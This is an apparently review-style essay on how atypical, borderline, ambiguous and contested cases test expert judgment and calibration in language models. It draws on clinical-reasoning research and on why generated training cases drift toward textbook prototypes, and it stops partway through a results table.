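# Borderline, ambiguous and atypical cases as tests of expert judgment in language models

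## Expert judgment, prototype matching and the kinds of hard case

Language models now answer questions in medicine, law and other fields that require years of training. Developers often teach and test this ability with cases, which are short descriptions of a patient, a defendant or a contract, each paired with an answer. In many projects a second language model, the generator, writes the cases, and most of them are typical. A model can do well on typical cases either by weighing the evidence as an expert would or by prototype matching, which means answering according to how closely a case resembles the typical member of a category. The two strategies can give different answers when a case is atypical, ambiguous or borderline, so researchers use such cases to test for judgment. The same cases also test calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right,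 or how many experts would agree with it.

### Prototypes, exemplars and illness scripts

The idea of a prototype comes from experiments on people. In the late 1960s Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught volunteers to sort patterns of dots that were distortions of originals they had not been shown. When the originals appeared in a later test, the volunteers sorted them about as well as the patterns they had practised on, and better than other new distortions. They seemed to have formed an average of the patterns in each group. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch extended the idea to everyday categories. People rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. On her account, members of a category share a loose set of features, and a member is more typical the more of those features it has.

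Exemplar theories hold that people remember individual members of a category, rather than an average, and put a new case into the category whose remembered members it most resembles. Someone who has met one odd case can therefore recognise the next one like it, whereas averaging would have obscured its unusual features. Prototype and exemplar theories predict much the same failure on odd cases for a learner who has met only typical ones, because none of the remembered examples is closer to an odd case than their average is.

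Both accounts have support in medicine. According to *Transformation and Articulation of Clinical Data*, a protocol for a literature review on clinical reasoning, George Bordage brought prototype theory into the field. In this theory, clinicians abstract the features of the cases they meet into a brief, typical description. Papa and Li (2015), in *Evidence of the preferential use of disease prototypes over case exemplars*, found that first-year medical students relied more on disease prototypes than on remembered cases, both before and after training in diagnosis. Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991), in *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, found exemplar effects in a more experienced group, residents and general practitioners, who diagnosed a skin disorder better if they had earlier seen a similar-looking case than if they had seen a dissimilar case of the same disorder.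 The advantage was still present after two weeks.

In a third account, a clinician matches the patient against an illness script, a term Paul Feltovich and Howard Barrows coined in 1984 for a clinician's organised knowledge of a disease. A script has three parts. The enabling conditions are background facts that make the disease more or less likely, such as age, occupation or recent travel. The fault is what has gone wrong in the body, and the consequences are the complaints and signs that follow. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a young woman who holds the left side of her head and reports that her headache started slowly. The physician thinks of migraine at once, expects throbbing pain and a dislike of light, and asks about both. If the answers fit, he can stop there. If he finds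 a fever, which is not part of the migraine script, he also thinks of brain abscess, slows down and looks for evidence to distinguish the two.

Researchers still disagree about which of these structures underlies expert performance. Geoffrey Norman, Lee Brooks and their colleagues argue that experts draw on memories of specific patients, and that novices rely on general scripts because they lack such memories. *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* describes the disagreement. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, think it likely that several kinds of structure coexist in a physician's memory.

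### How experts differ from novices

Research in the 1970s looked for a superior method of reasoning in experts and did not find one. Success on one case also did not predict success on another, even within a single specialty. Schmidt and Mamede recount that students and experienced physicians both form a few hypotheses early and then test them, but the experts' hypotheses are better. In a 1982 study, physicians whose first hypotheses did not include the right diagnosis went on to miss it in about six cases out of seven.

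Experts know more than novices and organize their knowledge differently. Schmidt and Rikers (2007), in *How expertise develops in medicine*, contrast two explanations of a feverish drug user with low blood pressure. A sixth-year student describes the dirty needle, the bacteria, the toxins they release and the widening of the arteries. A specialist in internal medicine explains the case in one sentence, using the word "sepsis". With practice, physicians also learn the enabling conditions, which are the features of a patient's background that make a disease more likely. They learn these mostly from patients and hardly at all from teaching. Paul Hobus gave doctors 16 short cases, each consisting of a patient's background and a single complaint. Experienced doctors diagnosed almost twice as many as inexperienced ones, but this advantage disappeared when he removed the background.

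*Diagnostic Reasoning by Expert Clinicians* (Kumar, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) compared 17 internists whom at least five colleagues had named as outstanding diagnosticians with 19 others at the same hospital. The named experts scored higher on searching for and choosing between illness scripts (4.46 against 4.13 on a six-point scale, p = 0.029), but the groups did not differ significantly on the other three elements of reasoning. This is weak evidence because the physicians rated themselves and the one significant difference would not remain significant after correcting for four comparisons.

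Experts still seem to match cases to prototypes. Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt (1996), in *The influence of medical expertise, case typicality, and illness script component*, gave 30 family physicians and 30 sixth-year students the name of a disease, showed them a patient's description line by line, and asked how probable it was that the patient had the disease. They wrote four descriptions for each of 16 diseases, combining a typical or atypical background with typical or atypical symptoms. When both were typical, the physicians' average estimate was 80% and the students' was 73%. When both were atypical, each group averaged 41%. An atypical background alone lowered the physicians' estimates by 20 percentage points and the students' by 11. The physicians were therefore at least as responsive to typicality as the students, and more responsive to background.

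Lower confidence in an odd case is reasonable, since an odd description is weaker evidence for the disease. Custers and colleagues measured reading speed and belief but did not score diagnoses against a correct answer, so their data cannot show whether matching caused wrong diagnoses.

*The development of expertise in dermatology* (Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues, 1989) measured the accuracy of six people at each of five levels of training, who diagnosed skin disorders from 100 slides, two typical and three atypical for each of 20 common disorders. Accuracy rose from 21% among medical students to 87% among dermatologists. Typical slides made up a constant share of the errors at all the higher levels, and the dermatologists still misdiagnosed slides that residents found easy. If the dermatologists had mastered a complete set of rules, their remaining errors should have been on the atypical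 and difficult slides. Errors also took longer than correct answers, which suggests that haste did not cause them. Norman and colleagues concluded that expertise in this field is largely fast pattern recognition, and that experts go wrong when they confuse a slide with a similar one they have seen before. Schmidt and Mamede cite an experiment in which even an irrelevant similarity, the patient's occupation, shared with an earlier case, shifted the diagnosis.

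So pattern recognition alone is not a sign of poor judgment. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* (Raharjanti, Wiguna and colleagues, 2021) describes it as quick and often right for typical patients, but prone to fail when the presentation is atypical or fits several conditions. The physician was right to match his patient to the migraine script, but would have been wrong to keep to migraine after he had found the fever. Matching becomes a fault when it overrides decisive evidence, so a useful test has to include such evidence. A related failure is the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps people from seeing a better one.

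### Four kinds of hard case

The terms "hard", "edge" and "ambiguous" cover at least four situations that call for different answers, though writers on the subject often use them interchangeably. Only the first example below comes from a published test; the others are invented.

| Kind | What makes it hard | Example | Is there a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical | It lacks the usual features of its category or has unexpected ones | An inflamed gallbladder that causes pain high in the middle of the abdomen, not on the right | Yes |
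| Borderline | It lies close to the threshold between two categories or two courses of action | A defendant with schizophrenia who understands the charge but only half follows her lawyer's advice: is she competent to stand trial? | Only if a rule fixes the threshold exactly |
| Ambiguous | The available evidence supports more than one answer | A photograph of a rash that could be eczema or a fungal infection, before any laboratory test | There is a fact of the matter, but the evidence does not settle it |
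| Contested | A panel of qualified experts disagrees when asked | Ten cardiologists split six to four on a blood thinner for a frail man of 88 who often falls | None that the panel shares |

Ambiguous and borderline cases are the easiest to confuse with each other. More evidence resolves an ambiguous case, as a skin scraping would show whether the rash is fungal, but it may not resolve a borderline one. A psychiatrist could interview the defendant for another week, learn precisely how much she understands, and still have to decide whether that is enough. Raharjanti and colleagues describe a forensic psychiatrist who holds two scripts in mind, competent and incompetent, and chooses the one that the interview supports more strongly. The interview in their example decides between the scripts, but in a borderline case it supports both almost equally.

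Expertise should help with atypical cases more than with ambiguous ones. Norman, Brooks and colleagues predicted this for skin slides, reasoning that some ambiguous slides probably hold too little information for an accurate diagnosis, so extra training should bring little improvement on them. A test writer who mixes the two kinds of case will therefore blame a model for failing to find an answer that the case does not contain.

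"Contested" differs from the other labels because it describes how a panel of experts answers. Applying it requires asking the experts and counting their answers, because the text of a case doesn't show whether they disagree. The counts give the expert answer distribution, which is the share of the panel that gives each answer. Borderline cases will often be contested, but an ambiguous case need not be, since every dermatologist shown the rash may agree that it needs a scraping. A panel can also agree on a wrong answer, or split over a case that a later biopsy settles.

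The right level of confidence depends on the kind of case. An atypical case can deserve a firm answer once someone has noticed the decisive evidence. For the rash, a model should divide its probability between the possible diagnoses or request the test. For the man of 88, 99% confidence in recommending the drug would be too high because experts disagree, even though the majority would recommend it.

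### Why typical cases cannot separate the two abilities

Suppose a test contains 1,000 cases, 950 typical and 50 atypical. A prototype matcher and an expert both answer 98% of the typical cases correctly, but the matcher answers 20% of the atypical cases correctly and the expert answers 80%.

| | 950 typical | 50 atypical | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype matcher | 931 right | 10 right | 941 (94.1%) |
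| Expert | 931 right | 40 right | 971 (97.1%) |

A gap of 60 percentage points on atypical cases shrinks to three points in the overall score. When two test-takers tie on typical cases, the gap in their total scores equals the gap on atypical cases multiplied by the share of atypical cases in the test, here 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. If only one in a hundred of the generated cases is atypical, the gap in total scores is 0.6 points. If none are, the two scores are equal, and a larger test of the same sort will not distinguish the test-takers.

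A three-point gap could also easily be due to chance on a smaller test. With 200 cases in the same mix, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about two points, if the scores are treated as independent. The ranking could even reverse if the expert scored 94% on the typical cases, perhaps from looking for complications that were not there. The expert would then have 893 + 40 = 933 right answers and rank below the matcher. Scoring the 50 atypical cases separately would still show the expert ahead, 40 to 10.

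### What happened when the usual phrases changed

Real test-takers show a similar pattern, and the clearest example comes from medical students. In *Automated Item Generation*, Westacott, Badger and colleagues (2023) took 50 multiple-choice questions from the shared bank of the UK medical schools and produced variants of each that were supposed to be interchangeable. They used template software, not a language model, to fill in different ages, test results and symptom descriptions. From 15 variants of each question, the team chose the four that differed most and put one into each of four exam papers. Each of 12 schools gave one of these papers to its final-year students, 2,218 in total.

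A separate panel of nine judges set the pass standard for each exam paper using a version of the Angoff method, in which each judge estimates how likely a minimally competent student is to get a question right. Their estimates made it possible to compare the variants' actual difficulty with what experienced examiners expected.

After the team removed four faulty questions, average scores on the papers ranged from 55% to 65%, while the panels' standards ranged only from 58% to 61%. For 21 of the remaining 46 questions, the share of students who answered correctly differed by at least 15 percentage points between the easiest and hardest variants. Two of the researchers compared the wordings and found a likely reason for the difference in 14 of the 21, usually how far the wording was from the stock description of the disease, the "buzzwords" that students learn for examinations.

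One question asked for the best investigation in a patient with a kidney stone, whose pain textbooks describe as "loin to groin". The share of students who answered correctly ranged from 30% to 60% across variants and seemed to depend largely on whether the variant used that description. The panels' estimates ranged from 52% to 60%. In the gallbladder question, students did better when the pain was in its usual place, the right upper abdomen. When it was in the middle, more of them chose pancreatitis, although by chance those variants also had slightly higher levels of a pancreatic enzyme. A question about chronic lung disease was harder when the patient had lost two kilograms, an insignificant amount, and more students then ordered the scan they would want for suspected cancer.

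Westacott and colleagues suggest that the judges, with their richer illness scripts, reached the answer whatever the wording, and so did not foresee the trouble unfamiliar wording would cause. That fits the theory, but some of the variation may reflect stronger and weaker schools, because everyone at a school received the same paper and the papers had no questions in common. Differences between schools could hardly explain all of a 30-point spread on one question, though, when the papers' averages differed by only ten points. The "buzzword" explanation came from reading the variants after the results were known, and no experiment has tested it on these questions.

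The judging conditions would also have hidden the problem from anyone, because the judges had the correct answers in front of them and each panel saw only one variant of a question, so nobody could compare the classic wording with the unusual one. Judges who use the Angoff method also tend to pull their estimates towards the middle. The judges still picked up some of the differences. The standard differed by ten points or more between variants in 16 of the 46 questions, and across each paper their estimates correlated with students' results at between 0.65 and 0.83. They ranked the questions fairly well but underestimated how much some of the variants differed in difficulty. Westacott and colleagues recommend that examiners set a separate standard for every variant, even when the variants come from one template and look equivalent.

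## Why language models write typical cases

The template software in the UK examination study filled in whatever symptoms the team had listed, so some questions differed greatly from the standard description of a disease. A language model writes the symptoms itself, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and tends to return to the standard description. The causes are its training, the prompt, the way software draws tokens from the model's probabilities, and the selection of cases afterwards.

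### Next-token training

Training begins with next-token prediction, in which the model learns from a very large body of text to assign a probability to each possible next token. If most texts describe the pain of a kidney stone as "loin to groin", the model learns to give that phrase a high probability.

A model that had learned its training text perfectly would write common and rare descriptions as often as the text does, so learning from text does not by itself exaggerate typical cases. But the text differs from the patient population. Textbooks and revision guides repeat the classic picture of a disease, while case reports favor unusual patients because doctors publish them for being unusual. Atypical presentations also take many different forms, each of them rare, so the model has few examples of any one form to learn from.

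### Preference training

Developers then usually collect human judgments of which of two answers is better, fit a reward model that predicts those judgments, and adjust the language model to earn more reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text whatever its quality, and call this typicality bias. They point to psychological research in which people like what they have met before and take text that is easy to process to be truer and better. Their model of the reward is:

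r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer and r_true is the answer's real quality. π_ref(y | x) is the probability of the answer under the base model, before preference training, and is used as a measure of typicality. The weight α measures how much raters reward typicality, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt.

Preference training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. This problem has a known solution, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Substituting the reward turns the typicality term into exp((α/β) log π_ref), which equals π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels. The result is:

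π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is positive, γ is greater than 1. The second factor is the same for answers of equal quality, so among these answers training raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose a base model, asked for a case of some disease, writes a classic case with probability 0.6, a partly typical one with probability 0.3 and an atypical one with probability 0.1. With γ = 2 these become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so atypical cases fall from one in ten to one in fifty even though no rater thought them worse.

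*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tests whether the more typical answer, meaning the one a base model assigned higher probability, was also rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of the higher rating. Answers with equal correctness ratings can still differ in other qualities, such as clarity and length, which may explain some of the effect.

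These estimates cannot go straight into the formula for γ, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the regression used the average per token. For answers of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of about 0.003 on the total, which makes γ about 1.03 when β is 0.1. Even an exponent this close to 1 matters over a long text. If one answer's log-probability is lower by half a unit per token, training would reduce its probability relative to the other's by a factor of about 17. The data therefore support the direction of the bias, but they do not show that γ is anywhere near 2.

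Other work also suggests that preference training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, preserved diversity, while direct preference optimisation, which trains on the rated pairs, reduced it. After alignment, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, produced answers that all meant the same thing. This is not a problem when a question has one right answer. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models were more varied than the data they were meant to match, so narrowing is not inevitable.

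### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* is named after its proposed remedy, which is to change the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The argument assumes a model that always returns its most likely response. When asked for one joke, such a model returns the most likely joke, but when asked for five, it returns the most likely list, which contains five different jokes. If the list also includes probabilities, software can draw jokes from it in those proportions, and the draws can match the base model's variety.

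The proof shows only that this is possible, because it assumes that the model states the probabilities accurately. Stating a distribution does seem easier for these models than sampling from it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model returned the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the target distribution.

The experiments measured diversity as one minus the average similarity in meaning between responses, expressed as a percentage and averaged over models.

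| | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several responses with their probabilities, gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of asking for one response at a time. However, asking for a list without probabilities accounts for 59% to 89% of that gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no advantage over a plain request for all the answers. On a set of simple questions, with up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the original verbalized-sampling prompt reached 77.6% coverage, compared with 92.8% for the plain request.

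The variety mattered for training. Zhang, Yu and their colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition mathematics questions under each kind of prompt, and trained small models on them. Before this training, Qwen3-4B scored 40.7% on three mathematics tests. Training on questions requested one at a time lowered its score to 34.5%. Training on questions requested as a plain list raised it to 42.1%, and training on those requested as a list with probabilities raised it to 45.5%. No experiment used clinical cases, and more varied mathematics questions are not necessarily less typical.

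### Prompts that name the label

Developers commonly get labelled cases by putting the label in the prompt, as in "write a case of acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder). *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, for example, collected 9,000 clinical cases from three Chinese models with ten prompts in which only the name of the disease changed. In a clinic, the patient arrives with symptoms, and the diagnosis comes later or not at all. A model that starts from the diagnosis has to write a case that fits it, and the obvious features to include are the ones that identify the disease.

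If a language model makes each typical feature of a disease somewhat too common, it makes the full combination much too common. Suppose a disease has five classic features and each occurs independently in 70% of real patients. About 17% of patients then have all five. If the model includes each feature independently in 95% of the cases it writes, about 77% of its cases have all five, more than four times the real rate.

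*Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a scoping review, cites six studies that reported overly generic or stereotypical cases and several in which experts and students found generated cases realistic. These findings are compatible because a reader who compares a case with a mental picture of the disease will find the textbook version plausible, and a reader who sees one case at a time cannot notice that the rest of the set is equally typical.

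More specific prompts help somewhat. According to *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), prompts that name attributes such as domain, style and length produce more varied data than prompts that name only the class. But in a clinical case, those three attributes don't change which symptoms the patient has.

### Sampling at low temperature

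Software draws each token from the model's probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. A temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so T = 0.5 has the same effect on one choice as γ = 2. Many systems also use a cut-off called top-p, which keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to a chosen total and discards the rest. With a total of 0.9, top-p would keep the options with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3 and discard the one with 0.1. Developers accept this loss because the unlikely options also include nonsense.

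Raising the temperature is a poor way to obtain atypical cases. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work in which temperature was only weakly related to judged novelty and more strongly related to incoherence. An atypical case needs an unusual finding in an otherwise ordinary case, but a higher temperature makes the choice of every word more random.

### Filters and judge models

Generated data contain errors, so developers filter the data, often with other language models as judges. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), several models classify each example as safe or unsafe, and the example keeps its label only if a majority agrees. The filter in *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (2026) rejects any question without an objective and verifiable answer, then requires the rest to average at least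 8 out of 12 points from two judges. This filter is sensible for factual questions, but it would remove every case on which cardiologists split six to four.

The table shows how preference training, sampling and filtering affect the three invented case types. It assumes γ = 2, a temperature of 0.7 and a filter that keeps a case only if three judges independently confirm its label. Each judge confirms the label with probability 0.95 for classic cases, 0.8 for partly typical ones and 0.6 for atypical ones.

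| | Classic | Partly typical | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After preference training | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| After sampling at 0.7 | 87% | 12% | 0.5% |
| After the filter | 92% | 8% | 0.1% |

Atypical cases fall from one in ten to about one in 700. Real steps do not combine this neatly, because temperature acts on tokens rather than whole cases and judges tend to make the same mistakes. But atypical cases can almost disappear even when no single step is severe.

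There is little direct evidence that filters remove hard cases. *FLAMES* (2025), on mathematics problems, and *FaithLens* (2025), on detecting unsupported claims, both describe this as a risk. *PIKA* (2025) shows that selecting examples for quality does not ensure that they are difficult. The 30,000 examples with the highest reward scores in an existing synthetic dataset had an average difficulty of 3.01, compared with 7.39 for a set written to be hard. We cannot tell from this comparison whether the selection lowered the difficulty.

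Two results count against the worry. In *PADMÉ* (2026), where people compared pairs of agent records, filtering raised their average confidence by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2, so the surviving pairs were hardly easier to judge. Human majorities agreed with the label on just 14 of 36 pairs that the first judge had rejected, so most of the rejected labels were wrong. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), a model reviewed 31,777 generated questions on German law and kept 23,905. The paper concludes that the reviewer mainly removed noise and repetition rather than the rare questions that span several sections of a statute. The effect of filtering seems to depend largely on whether the judge checks a case against a source, as this reviewer did with the statute, or only reports whether it agrees.

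Agreement among model judges is also a poor guide to agreement among experts. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that language models agree more with each other than with human annotators. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), four models labelled Bengali social media posts with nearly the same distribution of labels, marking 65.3% of posts "Neutral" in sentiment. The paper attributes this to the models putting ambiguous posts in a default class. A contested case can therefore pass a consensus filter because every judge gives the same default answer. A model trained on the filtered data would see that case with one confident label or not at all, and either way would not learn from it to be less confident where experts disagree.

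### An audit of synthetic survey respondents

Surveys are a good way to test whether generated data are too narrow, because researchers can compare generated and real answers to each question. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 language models fill in a 68-item questionnaire on work and organisational change that 263 Lithuanian employees had answered. Each model received the profiles of 100 of those employees, including age, education, role and sector, and answered as each person in turn.

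The models avoided the ends of the scale and overused its midpoint. Within one questionnaire, their answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for the employees. The models' answers were also too consistent across subscales that measure related but distinct qualities, such as vigour and dedication at work. In the human data, 33% of subscale pairs failed a standard test of whether they measure different things, compared with 67% in the models' data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesise that a model reduces a profile to one general impression, such as "hardworking", and answers every question to match.

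They also combined five measures, including the spread of answers and the correlations between items, into a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The best model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces answer frequencies and correlations without understanding language, scored 0.82 when fitted to the other 163 employees. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. Averaging the answers of all 37 models gave 0.56, worse than any model alone, so pooling them did not restore the missing variety. A simple classifier could tell each model's answers from human ones almost perfectly, with a median area under the curve of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance.

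The models got average differences between groups about right. Changing a profile from non-manager to manager, or the reverse, moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. But the models made people too uniform in other respects. A generator with the same fault would get the average case of each disease right but produce too few cases near the boundary between two diseases.

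The audit covers one sample in one country and uses a questionnaire rather than clinical cases. Any method that predicts answers from a short profile should also produce somewhat narrow results, because best guesses vary less than people's real answers. Still, neither an instruction to avoid the bias nor examples of real answers eliminated the gap.

Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, compared six models' average answers with those of World Values Survey respondents in four countries. Of the 90 model averages, 94.4% differed significantly from the human ones. The mean of 16 randomly chosen respondents was closer to the truth than the synthetic mean in more than 86% of comparisons. This is evidence that the models' averages were inaccurate, which can happen whether or not their answers vary too little.

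### Older findings and what followed

In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse. When each new model trains on the output of the one before, rare patterns disappear first and the output becomes steadily more uniform. Model collapse takes repeated rounds of training, whereas the causes described above can act in a single round. The same year, Zhuoyan Li and colleagues reported that classifiers trained on generated text fell further behind those trained on human text as the task became more subjective.

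Later work tries to reduce the problem through careful generation and selection, and has begun to compare generated and human examples by how a model learns them, as in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026). In *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2026) generated sentences about everyday situations and kept those that were both plausible and unlike the others. With GPT-4o as judge, a Llama model trained on these sentences matched or beat human reference sentences 47.3% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the same model trained on an existing human-written dataset. The model trained on the human-written dataset also produced output that was less varied in meaning. Generated data can therefore be better than human data when developers select for variety as well as quality. Varying the prompt was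 not enough, because the generator still wrote very similar sentences when each prompt contained a new random set of examples.

### Varied wording and identical cases

Most of these remedies are meant to increase diversity, but low diversity and high typicality are different defects. A set with one textbook case for each of 1,000 diseases would be very diverse but contain no atypical cases. If the set instead had a thousand versions of the patient whose inflamed gallbladder hurts in the middle of the abdomen, every case would be atypical, but the set would be monotonous. A developer who measures only diversity would prefer the first set, even though it can't be used to distinguish expert judgment from prototype matching.

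Diversity scores can also mislead. When Zhang, Peng and Bollegala trained the Llama model on the human-written dataset, its score for variety of wording rose from 80.3 to 84.7, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 35.1 to 30.7. Scores for clinical cases can mislead in a similar way. A 44-year-old taxi driver in Leeds and a 31-year-old teacher in Lagos can both have pain from loin to groin and blood in the urine. The two case descriptions share few words, and even a measure of meaning will register the different jobs and cities, but the evidence for a kidney stone is the same in both.

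A better check would reduce each case to the findings that bear on the diagnosis, count how often each combination occurs, and compare those frequencies with the ones in real patients. This would also show when a set is as typical as it should be. If six in ten patients have the classic picture, so should six in ten generated cases. Such comparisons are rare. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* reviews earlier studies that used language models to write medical vignettes, and reports that none was designed to capture or analyse how patients present across a whole population.

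## Prompting a generator for ambiguous cases

The simplest way to get fewer typical cases is to ask the generator for ambiguous ones. To check whether this works, a developer needs a measure of ambiguity that software can apply to thousands of texts. Irene Lago, Ana Ezquerro and David Vilares get one from a classifier in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*. They train a small language model to predict the labels of the generated texts and record how its predictions for each text change during training.

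### Measuring difficulty with a classifier

Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced this technique in 2020 for texts written by people, and called the resulting charts data maps. Suppose that text x has label y in the dataset, and that researchers check the classifier at T points during training. At point t it assigns that label the probability p_t(y | x). Three numbers summarise the history of the text:

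Mean probability: γ = (1/T) Σ p_t(y | x)

Variability: σ = √[(1/T) Σ (p_t(y | x) − γ)²]

Correctness: α = the share of the T points at which y is the classifier's most probable label

The paper calls γ "confidence", but γ is an average over training, not the stated confidence that calibration is about. A text is easy if its mean probability is high and its variability is low, hard if both are low, and ambiguous if its variability is high. The table gives four invented histories for a task with two labels.

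| Probability of the assigned label at five points | Mean probability | Variability | Correctness | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 1.0 | Easy |
| 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0 | Hard |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.30, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.6 | Ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.6 | Ambiguous |

The texts in the third and fourth rows fall in the same region for different reasons. The classifier keeps changing its prediction for the third. For the fourth, it starts with the wrong label and ends nearly certain of the right one, as it might with an unusual text whose label is clear. High variability can therefore indicate an atypical case as well as an ambiguous one. The hard region is also mixed, because when a text is mislabeled, a classifier may keep predicting a different label.

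### Four prompts for the same task

Lago and colleagues generated data for four standard language tasks: rating film reviews on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, marking the emotions in Twitter posts, tagging parts of speech, and dependency parsing (mapping the grammatical links between words in a sentence). They used six open models from the Gemma, Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

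The naive prompt describes the task, gives the usual length of a real review and asks for 20 reviews with one named label, such as "very positive". The exemplified prompt adds two real reviews. The difficulty-aware prompt replaces those with six real reviews, two each from the easy, ambiguous and hard regions of the human data, and marks each with its region. The ambiguous-targeted prompt shows the same six and adds an instruction to write only ambiguous texts, which should challenge a classifier without being impossible to label.

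All four prompts name the label, so even the last one is a request for a review that is both ambiguous and very positive. One of its ambiguous examples is "a powerful, chilling, and affecting study of one man's dying fall". The review is clearly favorable, so the doubt is presumably between "positive" and "very positive". That makes it a borderline case on an arbitrary scale rather than a case of conflicting evidence.

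The team removed near-duplicates, which were so common that it often had to generate between three and 25 times as many texts as it needed. It then trained a RoBERTa classifier on each dataset and compared the data maps.

### What the prompts changed

The prompts had no consistent effect. The paper compares datasets using Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random text from the first set has a higher value than a random text from the second, minus the probability that it has a lower one. Delta runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no systematic difference. In the table, a positive number means that the ambiguous-targeted prompt raised the measure relative to the naive one.

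| Generator | Variability, film reviews | Mean probability, film reviews | Variability, emotion posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | +0.17 | +0.26 | −0.24 |
| Olmo 7B | +0.12 | +0.28 | +0.20 |
| Qwen 8B | +0.20 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| Gemma 4B | +0.10 | +0.04 | −0.14 |
| Gemma 12B | −0.08 | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 27B | +0.24 | −0.17 | +0.04 |

On film reviews, the request raised variability for five of the six generators. In about 62% of random pairs, a review that Gemma 27B wrote under the ambiguous-targeted prompt was more variable than one it wrote under the naive prompt. The six marked examples without the instruction had almost no effect on variability, except with Llama. But Llama's and Olmo's reviews also rose in mean probability, so they became easier on average, which is the opposite of what a developer would want.

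On emotion posts, variability rose for some generators and fell for others. The largest change was in Olmo's posts, whose mean probability fell sharply (delta −0.50). A classifier trained on those posts scored 34.2 on real ones, compared with 27.4 for one trained on posts from the naive prompt. A score of 100 would mean finding exactly the right emotions in every post. The harder data seem to have been more useful in this case, but this is one favourable result among dozens of comparisons.

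Most of the synthetic sentiment and emotion data were also easier than the human data, meaning the classifier got the label right at more points in training. Gemma 27B produced no hard-to-learn emotion posts, even though its prompt contained hard examples. In dependency parsing, however, the synthetic sentences were much harder to learn than the human ones, and none fell in the easy region of the data map, because the generators often labeled the grammar incorrectly. A classifier trained on Gemma 12B's sentences scored 24.9 on real text, compared with 93.2 for one trained on human annotations. Bad labels can therefore make a dataset look difficult on a data map.

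### Selecting the hard examples afterwards

If a prompt does not produce enough hard texts, a developer can generate many and keep the hard ones. Lago and colleagues tested several selection rules by training classifiers on a third of each dataset. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy, in percent, on real film reviews.

| Source of training data | All data | Random third | Third with highest mean probability | Third with highest correctness |
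|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.1 | 54.2 | 56.5 | 59.3 |
| Llama 8B | 40.7 | 37.0 | 17.6 | 39.0 |
| Olmo 7B | 43.0 | 17.6 | 38.6 | 38.3 |
| Qwen 8B | 40.4 | 37.0 | 28.9 | 35.5 |
| Gemma 12B | 38.3 | 38.7 | 19.9 | 42.4 |

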